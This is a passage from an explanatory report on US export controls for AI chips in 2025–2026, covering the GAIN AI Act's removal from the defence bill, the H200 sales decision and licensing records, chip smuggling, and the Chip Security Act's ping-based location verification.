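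### How the measure entered and left the bill without its own vote

The Senate passed its defence bill on 9 October by 77 votes to 20. That vote is a poor measure of support for the GAIN AI Act because it covered the whole bill. According to Washington Technology, party leaders had put the measure into a package of amendments that they treated as noncontroversial, despite Nvidia's campaign. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Activity* (2025) shows that senators adopted the substitute text of the bill by unanimous consent and approved dozens of other amendments by voice vote. Banks and Warren's amendment did not get a recorded vote that day, though a few other proposals did, such as Bernie Sanders's proposal to cut the Pentagon's budget, which lost by 10 to 88.

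The House had already passed its own defence bill on 10 September. Moolenaar had filed a matching chip amendment with the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may consider, but the bill passed without any similar provision. The two houses therefore had to agree on whether the final law would include the measure.

The leaders of the two Armed Services committees negotiated the differences between the House and Senate among themselves, as they had done for several recent defence bills. The houses could instead have appointed a conference committee, a formal group of members from both. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) sets out what followed. On 8 December the leaders published their agreement as an amendment to an unrelated Senate bill. The House approved it on 10 December by 312 to 112. The Senate accepted it unchanged on 17 December, again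 by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it the next day.

The GAIN AI Act was not in the agreement. Because the negotiators had written a new text, nobody had to propose removing the measure or vote on its removal. Once the text reached the Senate floor, a senator who wanted the measure back could vote against the whole defence bill or try to amend it, and any change would have sent the bill back to the House a week before Christmas.

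This procedure also makes it hard to say why the measure failed. The White House's opposition probably mattered a lot, since Trump could have vetoed the bill, and the House negotiators had no provision of their own to defend. The case for crediting the "doomer" campaign is weaker, because it had not stopped the measure in the Senate. Huang also lobbied in person, meeting Republican senators in Washington that December.

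Hawks got some of what they wanted in the final law, which restricts American investment in advanced technology in China and other adversarial countries. MeriTalk reported that Warren welcomed that provision as an important step. Some senators turned to a separate bill, the SAFE CHIPS Act, which would have stopped the Commerce Department from loosening its limits on chip exports.

The negotiators also left out a federal ban on state AI laws, which Trump wanted. He had used the race argument for it, writing that the American lead "won't last long" if 50 states took part in making rules and approving AI. Many safety advocates opposed such a ban because states were passing rules that Congress had not, so they lost the restriction on chips for China but avoided the ban. Hawks had no comparable reason to care about the ban. The negotiators dropped both provisions in the same private talks, but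 this does not show that anyone traded one for the other.

On 8 December, the day negotiators published their text of the defence bill, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In January 2026, BIS adopted a licensing policy for such sales that gave American customers a priority similar to the one in the GAIN AI Act, which Congress had just left out of the bill.

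## The H200 decision and what came of it, November 2025 to November 2026

While Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, Jensen Huang asked Trump to let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip. Trump instead allowed sales of the weaker H200. By November 2026, the government had approved hundreds of thousands of chips, but very few had reached China.

### The request to sell a Blackwell chip

Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October 2025. *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reports that he had wanted to discuss Huang's request there but decided against it after his aides objected. *Top Trump aides opposed export of Nvidia Blackwell chips to China*, The Fly's summary of that Wall Street Journal report, names Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick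 as opponents. Officials told Trump that the sales would threaten national security and improve China's AI data centres.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but later events fit its account. Trump told reporters on 30 October that he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's access to China in general but not the approval of Blackwell sales, as Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025) reported. A week later, the White House had reportedly told federal agencies that Nvidia would get no licences for its scaled-down chip, according to investingLive's *US blocks Nvidia's scaled-down AI chip sales to China despite Trump hints* (2025). Lutnick's opposition contrasts with his defence of H20 sales in July as a way to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He apparently did not think this reasoning extended to Nvidia's newest chips.

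The scaled-down chip was probably the B30A. Tom's Hardware expected it to have half the computing power and half the memory of the B300, the best Blackwell chip. Halving a chip's performance does little to restrain a buyer who can link thousands of chips. The Institute for Progress calculated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

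### The December decision

On 24 November, Lutnick told Bloomberg that Trump was considering the H200 instead (S&P Global, 2025). Trump announced his decision on Truth Social two weeks later. Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and the United States would get 25 percent of the revenue, up from 15 percent for the H20, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. The decision also covered AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X.

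Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later said in a bureau press release that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gave other reasons for allowing the sales. It argued that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best product, and that China had told its companies not to buy Nvidia chips, so the American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted".

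ITIF's second point is hard to reconcile with Kessler's. If Beijing was willing to keep American chips out to protect its own chipmakers, lifting the American ban would not make China dependent on those chips and would only shift responsibility for the shortage to Beijing.

### How much stronger the H200 is

The table uses the same TPP formula as before. The ranges for Blackwell chips cover two versions, one in ordinary servers and a faster one called the GB300, which performs 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, according to the Institute for Progress. The B30A column lists half the B300's figures.

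| | H20 | H200 | B30A | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 27,000 to 30,000 | 54,000 to 60,000 |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 4.0 | 4.8 | about 4 | 8.0 |

S&P Global cited an estimate that the H200 was twice as powerful as the H20. By total processing performance (TPP), it is 6.7 times as powerful, but its memory is only 1.2 times as fast. The decision therefore helped Chinese companies that wanted to train models much more than those that wanted to run them, because the H20 was already good at generating text.

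TPP also overstates how far the H200 was behind Blackwell in practice. The B300's TPP is at least 3.4 times as high, but that figure depends on 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 does not support. In 8-bit arithmetic, the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast (4,500 ÷ 1,979). No developer was known to be training large models purely in 4-bit arithmetic in 2025. The Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese company could use H200s to match an American training cluster at about 50 percent higher cost.

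The same analysis estimated that, without any sales or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China would. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The 1.2 figure assumes that Chinese orders are very large and that American developers do not use 4-bit arithmetic.

The estimate rests on several other assumptions:

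- Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwell chips, getting 70 percent of the computing power for their money.
- The Chinese government would contribute up to $15 billion in subsidies.
- Nvidia's suppliers might move some production from Blackwell chips for Americans to H200s for China.
- Chinese factories would make only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026.

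The analysis also assumed that Beijing would let its companies buy H200s. That assumption was reasonable in early December but soon proved to be the weakest.

### What the January rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented Trump's decision with a rule of 15 January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip had to be on sale in the United States already, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualified, but the B30A would have exceeded the TPP limit.

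BIS would consider an application on its merits only if the exporter met conditions on supply, testing and the buyer. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applied.

Total exports of a chip to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received for use in the United States. BIS counted from the chip's first American delivery to the date of the application, so purchases from 2024 raised the limit even if Americans had since moved on to newer chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy* reports an estimate that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States, which would allow about one million for China.

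The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order for its advanced chips, taking normal delivery times into account. It also had to certify that it was not diverting factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for Americans.

An independent laboratory in the United States, with no financial interest in the seller or the buyer, had to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the exporter claimed. It could test a sample from each shipment.

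**Buyers and users.** Military users, intelligence users and organisations on the Entity List could not receive the chips or access them remotely. The exporter had to describe the buyer's physical security and customer-screening procedures, and list the intended remote users from China and seven other countries.

Another condition barred buyers that rent out computing power, and their customers, from transferring the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agreed. Read literally, this would prevent a developer that rented H200s from publishing the resulting model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does.

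BIS could approve a million H200s or almost none without changing the rule, because the volume limit was high but officials could apply the supply condition strictly. The Institute for Progress estimated that a million H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. By Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's production, they would have about 1.1 times the computing power of Huawei's chips. But Nvidia makes the H200 with the same TSMC manufacturing process as Blackwell chips, and both compete for the same kind of memory. If Americans were waiting for Blackwell chips, a strict official could have refused any new H200 production for China.

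The conditions on users were the hardest to enforce. Testing a chip in a US laboratory doesn't show who will be using it in Shanghai a year later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the controls depend on checks inside China, where American influence is limited. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from another think tank, IAPS, goes further and concludes that nobody can feasibly control who gets access to the chips there, so sales would also help prohibited military users.

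The rule was stricter on Chinese companies' data centres abroad than on those in China. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial, but it could apply for case-by-case review if it put them in Shanghai. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds, because American officials can inspect a building in Malaysia more easily than one in China. Companies would also have to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China, because the presumption of denial still applied to shipments from other countries.

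### How the government would get its 25 percent

That detour through the United States made the payment possible. On 14 January, Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and the MI325X. Without the detour, the chips could have gone directly from Taiwan to China and no American tariff would have applied. Under the new system, the payment worked as follows:

1. The chips arrive in the United States from Taiwan, and the importer pays the tariff.
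2. The laboratory tests them.
3. The exporter sends them to China under its BIS licence.

For a chip with a declared import value of $20,000, for example, the government would receive $5,000. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that the combination "effectively imposes a 25 percent export fee".

The arrangement was better designed to survive a legal challenge than the 15 percent share of H20 revenue. The constitutional ban on taxing exports does not cover import tariffs, and the government no longer had to rely on a private agreement with the companies it was licensing. An opponent could still argue that the chips were imported only so that the government could tax their export. BIS gave a separate reason for routing the chips through the United States, laboratory testing, although a laboratory in Taiwan could presumably test them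 too.

### The opposition and the SAFE CHIPS Act

Hawks in the Senate had tried to prevent such a decision before Trump announced it. On 4 December, Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced the *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025). Its co-sponsors were the Republicans Tom Cotton and David McCormick and the Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Andy Kim. Coons, Cotton and McCormick had also sponsored the GAIN AI Act.

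The bill would have required the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to sell advanced data-centre chips to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies headquartered there. The ban had no end date, though people often described it as a 30-month ban. The bill fixed the definition of an advanced chip for 30 months. After that, the department could change the technical limits if it briefed Congress in advance and a committee of several agencies approved the change by majority vote.

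The sponsors set the limits just above the H20:

| | H20 | Bill's limit |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, for a chip of the H20's density | 2,368 | 2,400 |
| Memory speed, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| Link speed, gigabytes per second | 900 | 1,100 |
| Memory and link speed combined | 4,900 | 5,000 |

The H200's TPP is more than six times the limit, so the bill would have left Trump's H20 decision alone while blocking the H200 and everything above it. Senator Pete Ricketts could therefore present the bill, in a statement from his office, as "codifying President Trump's current AI chip limitations". Four days later, those limitations were no longer Trump's policy, and Republicans who supported the bill would now have to oppose him openly.

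The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and got no further. The wtfvote.us tracking page *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* lists no vote, and in June 2026 the bill's last recorded step was still its referral to the committee. By November, lawmakers were discussing several chip measures for the next defence bill, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) does not name the SAFE CHIPS Act among them. The effort in Congress had moved to the AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

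Democrats also objected to the decision. Gregory Meeks introduced a House bill that named the H200 among the chips it would prohibit, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. On 22 December, he and Elizabeth Warren invoked the Export Control Reform Act to demand information from the Commerce Department about the planned sales. In January, Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) described a House hearing at which lawmakers and witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that American chips could change that.

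People worried about AI itself made much the same case. TheZvi, a blogger who often writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* that access to compute was America's greatest advantage, whatever other dangers AI might pose.

### Beijing's response and the first approvals

Chinese companies wanted the H200, but their government was reluctant to let them have it. The British research institute BISI reported in *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* that companies led by ByteDance were preparing orders worth up to $14 billion for 2026. Meanwhile, Beijing had told customs officials to block the chips and warned companies against buying them. On the day BIS released its rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

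The restrictions followed a disagreement in China. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, describes one camp that wanted to buy the best chips available to keep Chinese AI from falling further behind, and another that favoured self-reliance and wanted to protect the market for Chinese chips. The observatory also found Chinese state media openly admitting that the country lacked high-end compute. This makes it unlikely that Beijing turned down the H200 because Chinese developers did not need it.

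Washington was slow to approve sales too. In March 2026, the administration was considering limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had privately told Nvidia they wanted. AMD's chips would count towards the same limit, according to *Washington weighs 75,000 chip cap as H200 saga twists again* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Nvidia had still earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

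### What the licensing records show

The public learned how many chips the government had approved only on 19 November 2026, when Mast released the Commerce Department's licensing records. He used a power under the Export Control Reform Act, the law that Meeks and Warren had invoked a year earlier. The records show that from December 2025 to 11 May 2026, companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 percent.

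Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba appear in the records as buyers. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent and a similar number of AMD chips for a Tencent subsidiary, which together make up Tencent's 150,000. ByteDance received the same two approvals. Alibaba's 75,000 were all H200s. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that officials adopted the limit they had been considering in March but applied it to each supplier separately, so a company that bought from both Nvidia and AMD could get twice as many chips.

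Four of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies that it accuses of aiding China's military when Mast published the records:

| Buyer | Chips approved | When the Pentagon listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | June 2026 |

Together they had approval for 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had carried out a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

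His criticism is strongest for Tencent, which had been on the Pentagon's list for at least eleven months when officials approved its chips. The Pentagon added the other three after the period the records cover. But Eastland and Ford point out in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the Pentagon had briefly listed them in February before withdrawing that version of the list. Officials therefore had reason to look closely at them. None of these approvals necessarily broke the January rule, which uses BIS's own definitions of military users and the Entity List rather than the Pentagon's list.

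A New York Times investigation had raised similar concerns twelve days before the release. According to Lau and colleagues, the investigation found about two dozen Chinese companies with approval, including some with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Reuters had counted only about ten approved buyers in May. The counts are compatible, since the Times also included companies that assemble servers, and BIS may have approved more buyers after May.

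### Approved, shipped and stopped

None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. On 14 July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Legis1 called his testimony the first official confirmation that H200s were going to China. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping them. "Despite receiving some licenses, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China," it said in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

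These accounts agree once the dates are clear. Deliveries started between mid-May and mid-July, remained small, and ended by November. The licensing records stop before the first delivery, so they cannot show how many chips arrived. The figure of nearly 900,000 "shipments" in headlines was the number of chips that companies had permission to send.

Both governments contributed to the low number. Nvidia said that licensing took more than half a year and that its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Beijing discouraged purchases before the first licence was issued and had restricted the H200 by August. It is difficult to say which government's actions mattered more. Neither the protests in Congress nor the SAFE CHIPS Act had legally prevented any sales.

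The hawks' success was also easy to reverse. Nvidia had stopped shipping, but the January rule still allowed it to apply for licences. AMD, whose chips made up a substantial part of the approvals, said only that it complied with export control laws. Nvidia also kept selling less advanced chips in the region and earned $2.4 billion from them in the quarter to October, according to Eastland.

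## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over tracking chips, May 2025 to November 2026

An export licence is of little use if the buyer can secretly send the chips elsewhere. Nvidia's most powerful chips remained banned from export to China throughout the disputes over the H20 and the H200, but smugglers kept bringing them in. In May 2025, members of Congress from both parties proposed the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their chips were. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* contrasted the bill with a recent remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China.

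### The evidence of smuggling

Reporters and prosecutors had found a good deal of evidence of chip smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of the think tank IAPS said that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

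Estimates of the total are much less certain, because nobody can count smuggled chips directly and researchers have to guess how many cases they have missed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* puts the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, but gives no range or method. David Feith cited a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Both could be right, since Feith's range covers a longer period and counts one smuggled B300 as more than three H100s. But the top of his range is over five times the bottom, so neither figure can show whether smuggling is rising or falling.

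GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper supporting the bill, cites the Center for a New American Security for the claim that China relies on smuggled chips for up to 40 percent of its AI training capacity and up to 30 percent of its capacity to run AI.

DeepSeek was the best-known suspect. Shortly before the bill appeared, the House committee on China published a report concluding that the company had used Nvidia chips restricted from export to China, according to The Tribune's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors*. This does not prove smuggling, because DeepSeek could legally have bought its H800s before October 2023. In a more serious allegation, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using thousands of Blackwell chips that companies had installed in data centres in other countries, then dismantled and shipped to China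 once they passed inspection. Washington had not licensed those chips for China, so if the report is right, inspection at the approved address failed to prevent smuggling.

The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. *UNANIMOUS*, Bill Huizenga's press release of 26 March about the bill, mentions charges filed the week before against three people over chips worth billions of dollars. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives a figure of $2.5 billion, apparently for the same case. At the prices implied by the Action Fund's estimate, about $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, that would buy 50,000 to 70,000 chips, or fewer if the sum includes the rest of the servers. Even so, one case of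 this size would make an annual total of 140,000 believable. Dorsey writes that the Justice Department has "confirmed" the threat from smuggling, but the allegations in the indictment have not yet been tested in court.

BIS had few people to look for such schemes. Transformer calls its resources "extremely constrained", and GeoComply describes the agency as chronically understaffed. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, estimated that the bill would add work for ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress.

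### What the bill required

Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025. Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a House version, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), a week later. Its first sponsors also included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the China committee.

Cotton's text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covered the AI chips on the BIS control list and computers that contain them. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, a technical or physical check that an exported chip is in the country for which it was sold. The requirement would have applied before a chip was exported to any country, including allies. The text did not specify a method, requiring only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the bill became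 law.

Licence holders would also have had to report promptly to BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip

- was somewhere other than the location in the licence application,
- had gone to a different user, or
- had been tampered with, including any attempt to disable or deceive the location check.

The department could verify for itself where chips were and who owned them, and keep a record of each chip's location and current user.

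A second, more ambitious stage would require the Commerce and Defense Departments to study further mechanisms within a year. These included "workload verification", which checks what kind of computing a chip is doing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. If the Commerce Department found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within two more years. It would also report on new mechanisms each year for three years, and could recommend looser export rules for countries that bought chips equipped with them.

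Ways to change how a smuggled chip works could include a kill switch, which turns the chip off remotely, and geofencing, which stops it from working outside a permitted area. Cotton's original text neither required these nor ruled them out. A later version included a clause that, as quoted by the Action Fund, says nobody may construe the bill as requiring mechanisms that "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing. This wording stops BIS from citing the bill as a reason to demand a kill switch, but it does not forbid a manufacturer to build one, so it is weaker than the explicit ban the Action Fund describes.

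The sponsors made the main requirement more flexible too. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee lists periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site as acceptable mechanisms, along with certifications by American companies that keep secure control of their chips. An amendment from that August extended the deadline from 180 days to a year (House Rules Committee, 2025). These changes made compliance easier for companies but weakened the bill. An annual inventory might not catch a buyer who waits for the inspector to leave before dismantling the servers, as The Information says DeepSeek's suppliers did.

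### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Satellite navigation is a poor way to track AI chips, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The July draft also listed ping-based verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. GeoComply and Grunewald describe much the same procedure:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new message, called a challenge.
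2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from that particular chip.
3. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer, and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
4. Other trusted servers do the same. Each result puts the chip somewhere inside a circle around the server, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

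The servers also ping one another so that the system's operators can tell if a server is not where it should be.

The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the formula for the third step is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, and nothing can carry a message faster. In ordinary optical fibre, it travels about 200. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a company in Kuala Lumpur, and a trusted server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, sends the chip a message and receives a reply 6 milliseconds later. Because that is the time for a round trip, the chip is at most 300 × 6 ÷ 2 = 900 kilometres from Singapore, or 600 if the signal travels through fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

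| Round-trip time to Singapore | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance in fibre | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 milliseconds | 900 km | 600 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only over a link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

The fibre limit is more useful because it is tighter, but it assumes that the signal went through ordinary cable all the way. Radio signals in air travel at nearly the full speed of light, so a regulator who wants certainty should use the larger distance.

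The Action Fund says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. A single server could show that only if the chip's answer arrived within about half a millisecond if the signal travels at the speed of light, or 0.8 milliseconds in fibre, including the time the chip takes to sign the challenge. Several servers on different sides of a chip can narrow the area further, but Dorsey's claim of country-level precision, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, is safer.

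The method's main strength is that a smuggler can delay a chip's answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip in Shenzhen can appear further from Singapore than it is, but never closer. This holds only while the secret key stays inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a computer closer to Singapore, such as one in Kuala Lumpur.

### What a ping cannot prove

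A fast answer is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because internet cables take detours around mountains and undersea obstacles, busy networks delay messages, and equipment inside the data centre adds its own delays. GeoComply acknowledges all of this. Treating every slow answer as a sign of smuggling would mean accusing many honest customers, but ignoring slow answers would let smugglers go undetected. Placing servers close to the big data centres reduces the problem but does not remove it.

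A chip that does not respond to a ping may be broken, switched off, cut off from the internet for security reasons, or in China. Officials would have to visit the site or ask the owner for an explanation, which takes staff. Pings might have exposed the scheme that The Information described, because the chips would have stopped responding from their approved data centres. The pings would not necessarily have shown where the chips went.

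Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. Chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass every check. The ping does not affect how a chip runs, so a chip that officials have traced to Shenzhen would continue to work there. Tracing it could help prosecutors find the people responsible and let Nvidia refuse to sell to them again, but the shell company on the paperwork may already have disappeared.

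### The industry's objections

Nvidia framed its opposition as a matter of security, saying its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone used it.

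The Action Fund replied that Clipper let officials read private messages, whereas a ping measures only a delay. The chip's owner would run the software openly and could see what it did. Dorsey adds that a check need not reveal anything about the owner's data. These are good answers about pings. But if owners control the software, a smuggler who acquires a chip can switch it off. The less the software can do against its owner's wishes, the more the system depends on officials following up when chips stop responding.

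The Action Fund's assurances on privacy are too strong. It says location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report, but Cotton's text allowed the government to keep its own record of where every covered chip was. It also says the software would not show what a chip was computing. That is true of pings, but the text also ordered a study of mechanisms that would reveal this, so opponents had some reason to worry about what BIS might add later. The study had to consider whether additional mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities, but the first location checks would have started before it was finished.

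The second objection was that tracking might not work. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility before proceeding. They called the technology untested and wanted companies to validate it "at a global deployment scale" first. The Action Fund pointed out that nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it. It also quoted Nvidia as saying that location software was "technically feasible to develop", and researchers had already demonstrated the method on H100s.

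A demonstration shows that the principle works, but not how often a worldwide system would raise false alarms. The industry could reasonably ask for that figure, and a trial in a few countries could have provided it without years of review. The industry's complaint about the 180-day deadline was also fair, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. The deadline was realistic only if software was enough. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said Nvidia's documents showed that the chips already contained the necessary key. IAPS thought a rollout might take as little as six months.

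The trade groups also warned that tracking could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". Research from IAPS suggests that the direct costs would be small. IAPS estimated that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. By comparison, Nvidia earned more than $200 billion in its last full financial year. The estimates exclude the cost of audits, delayed shipments and lost sales. CBO did not estimate the cost of the mechanisms themselves, because it treats conditions on an export licence as something companies accept when they apply.

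The last objection, about foreign trust, is the hardest to test. If customers abroad believe that American chips send information to the US government, they may prefer Huawei's even if those are slower. China had already accused Nvidia of building backdoors into the H20. The Action Fund argued that tracking would help exports, because without it the United States must either restrict sales to whole regions or accept that some chips will reach China. Cotton's bill included the same argument, but promised only recommendations for looser rules. Foreign buyers would have had to accept tracking immediately, without knowing whether easier access would follow.

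### Who wanted chips tracked

The Action Fund and Heritage have very different political aims but used nearly the same arguments. Dorsey described an "arms race" that the country with the most computing power would win. The Action Fund warned that smuggled chips strengthened America's adversaries. It quoted David Sacks, who had opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

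Safety advocates had another reason to be interested, because a government that could verify where chips are, and perhaps one day how they are being used, could check whether developers were keeping to limits on AI. The Action Fund did not make this argument, which would have undermined its claim that the bill only concerned the location of chips.

Some supporters had a financial interest. GeoComply sells location technology and would have a large new market if Congress made location checks compulsory. It wrote its paper with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group. The paper's description of pings matches Grunewald's, and its point about the speed of light is simple physics. Its claim that a well-designed system can detect sophisticated deception deserves more caution because the paper includes no test results.

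The Trump administration was friendlier to the Chip Security Act than to the GAIN AI Act. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. But Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that tracking is useful only if the government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and he doubted that it would want to for much longer. After Trump had allowed H200 sales, GeoComply replied that Blackwell chips were still banned and that smugglers would concentrate on those.

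### The committee vote of 26 March 2026

The Super Micro indictment gave the bill new urgency. On 25 March 2026, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to support it, and the committee approved it the next day. Brian Mast, the committee's chair, said the bill was about "winning the AI Arms Race", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

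Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that afternoon that the committee had approved the bill by voice vote, which produces no count. Huizenga announced a unanimous vote of 42 to 0, and the congressional record supports him. Its entry for that day, reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, says the committee ordered the bill reported "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", meaning the clerk recorded each member's vote. Committees sometimes take a voice vote first and a recorded one later in the same meeting, which may explain the difference.

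The committee approved a substitute for the bill Huizenga and Foster had introduced. CBO's summary of the substitute lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, so the new text kept the flexibility of the 2025 drafts. This made a unanimous vote easier to get than it would have been for compulsory tracking devices. The House did not vote on the bill separately in the following months, and by December supporters were relying on the annual defence bill to get it passed.

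### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a software service that would let data-centre operators monitor the health of their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that it could also show where the chips were, which might deter smuggling. But customers had to opt in, and a smuggler was unlikely to do so.

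Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. As Nvidia describes it, the operator installs a small program on each server, which sends data on temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud. The program can read this information but cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can check what it collects. The software can also have a chip sign a daily report on its own configuration, and an Nvidia service checks the signature. This check works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200.

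On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would let them "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to the announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia was under heavy pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US officials were investigating, and Huang was about to testify in Congress.

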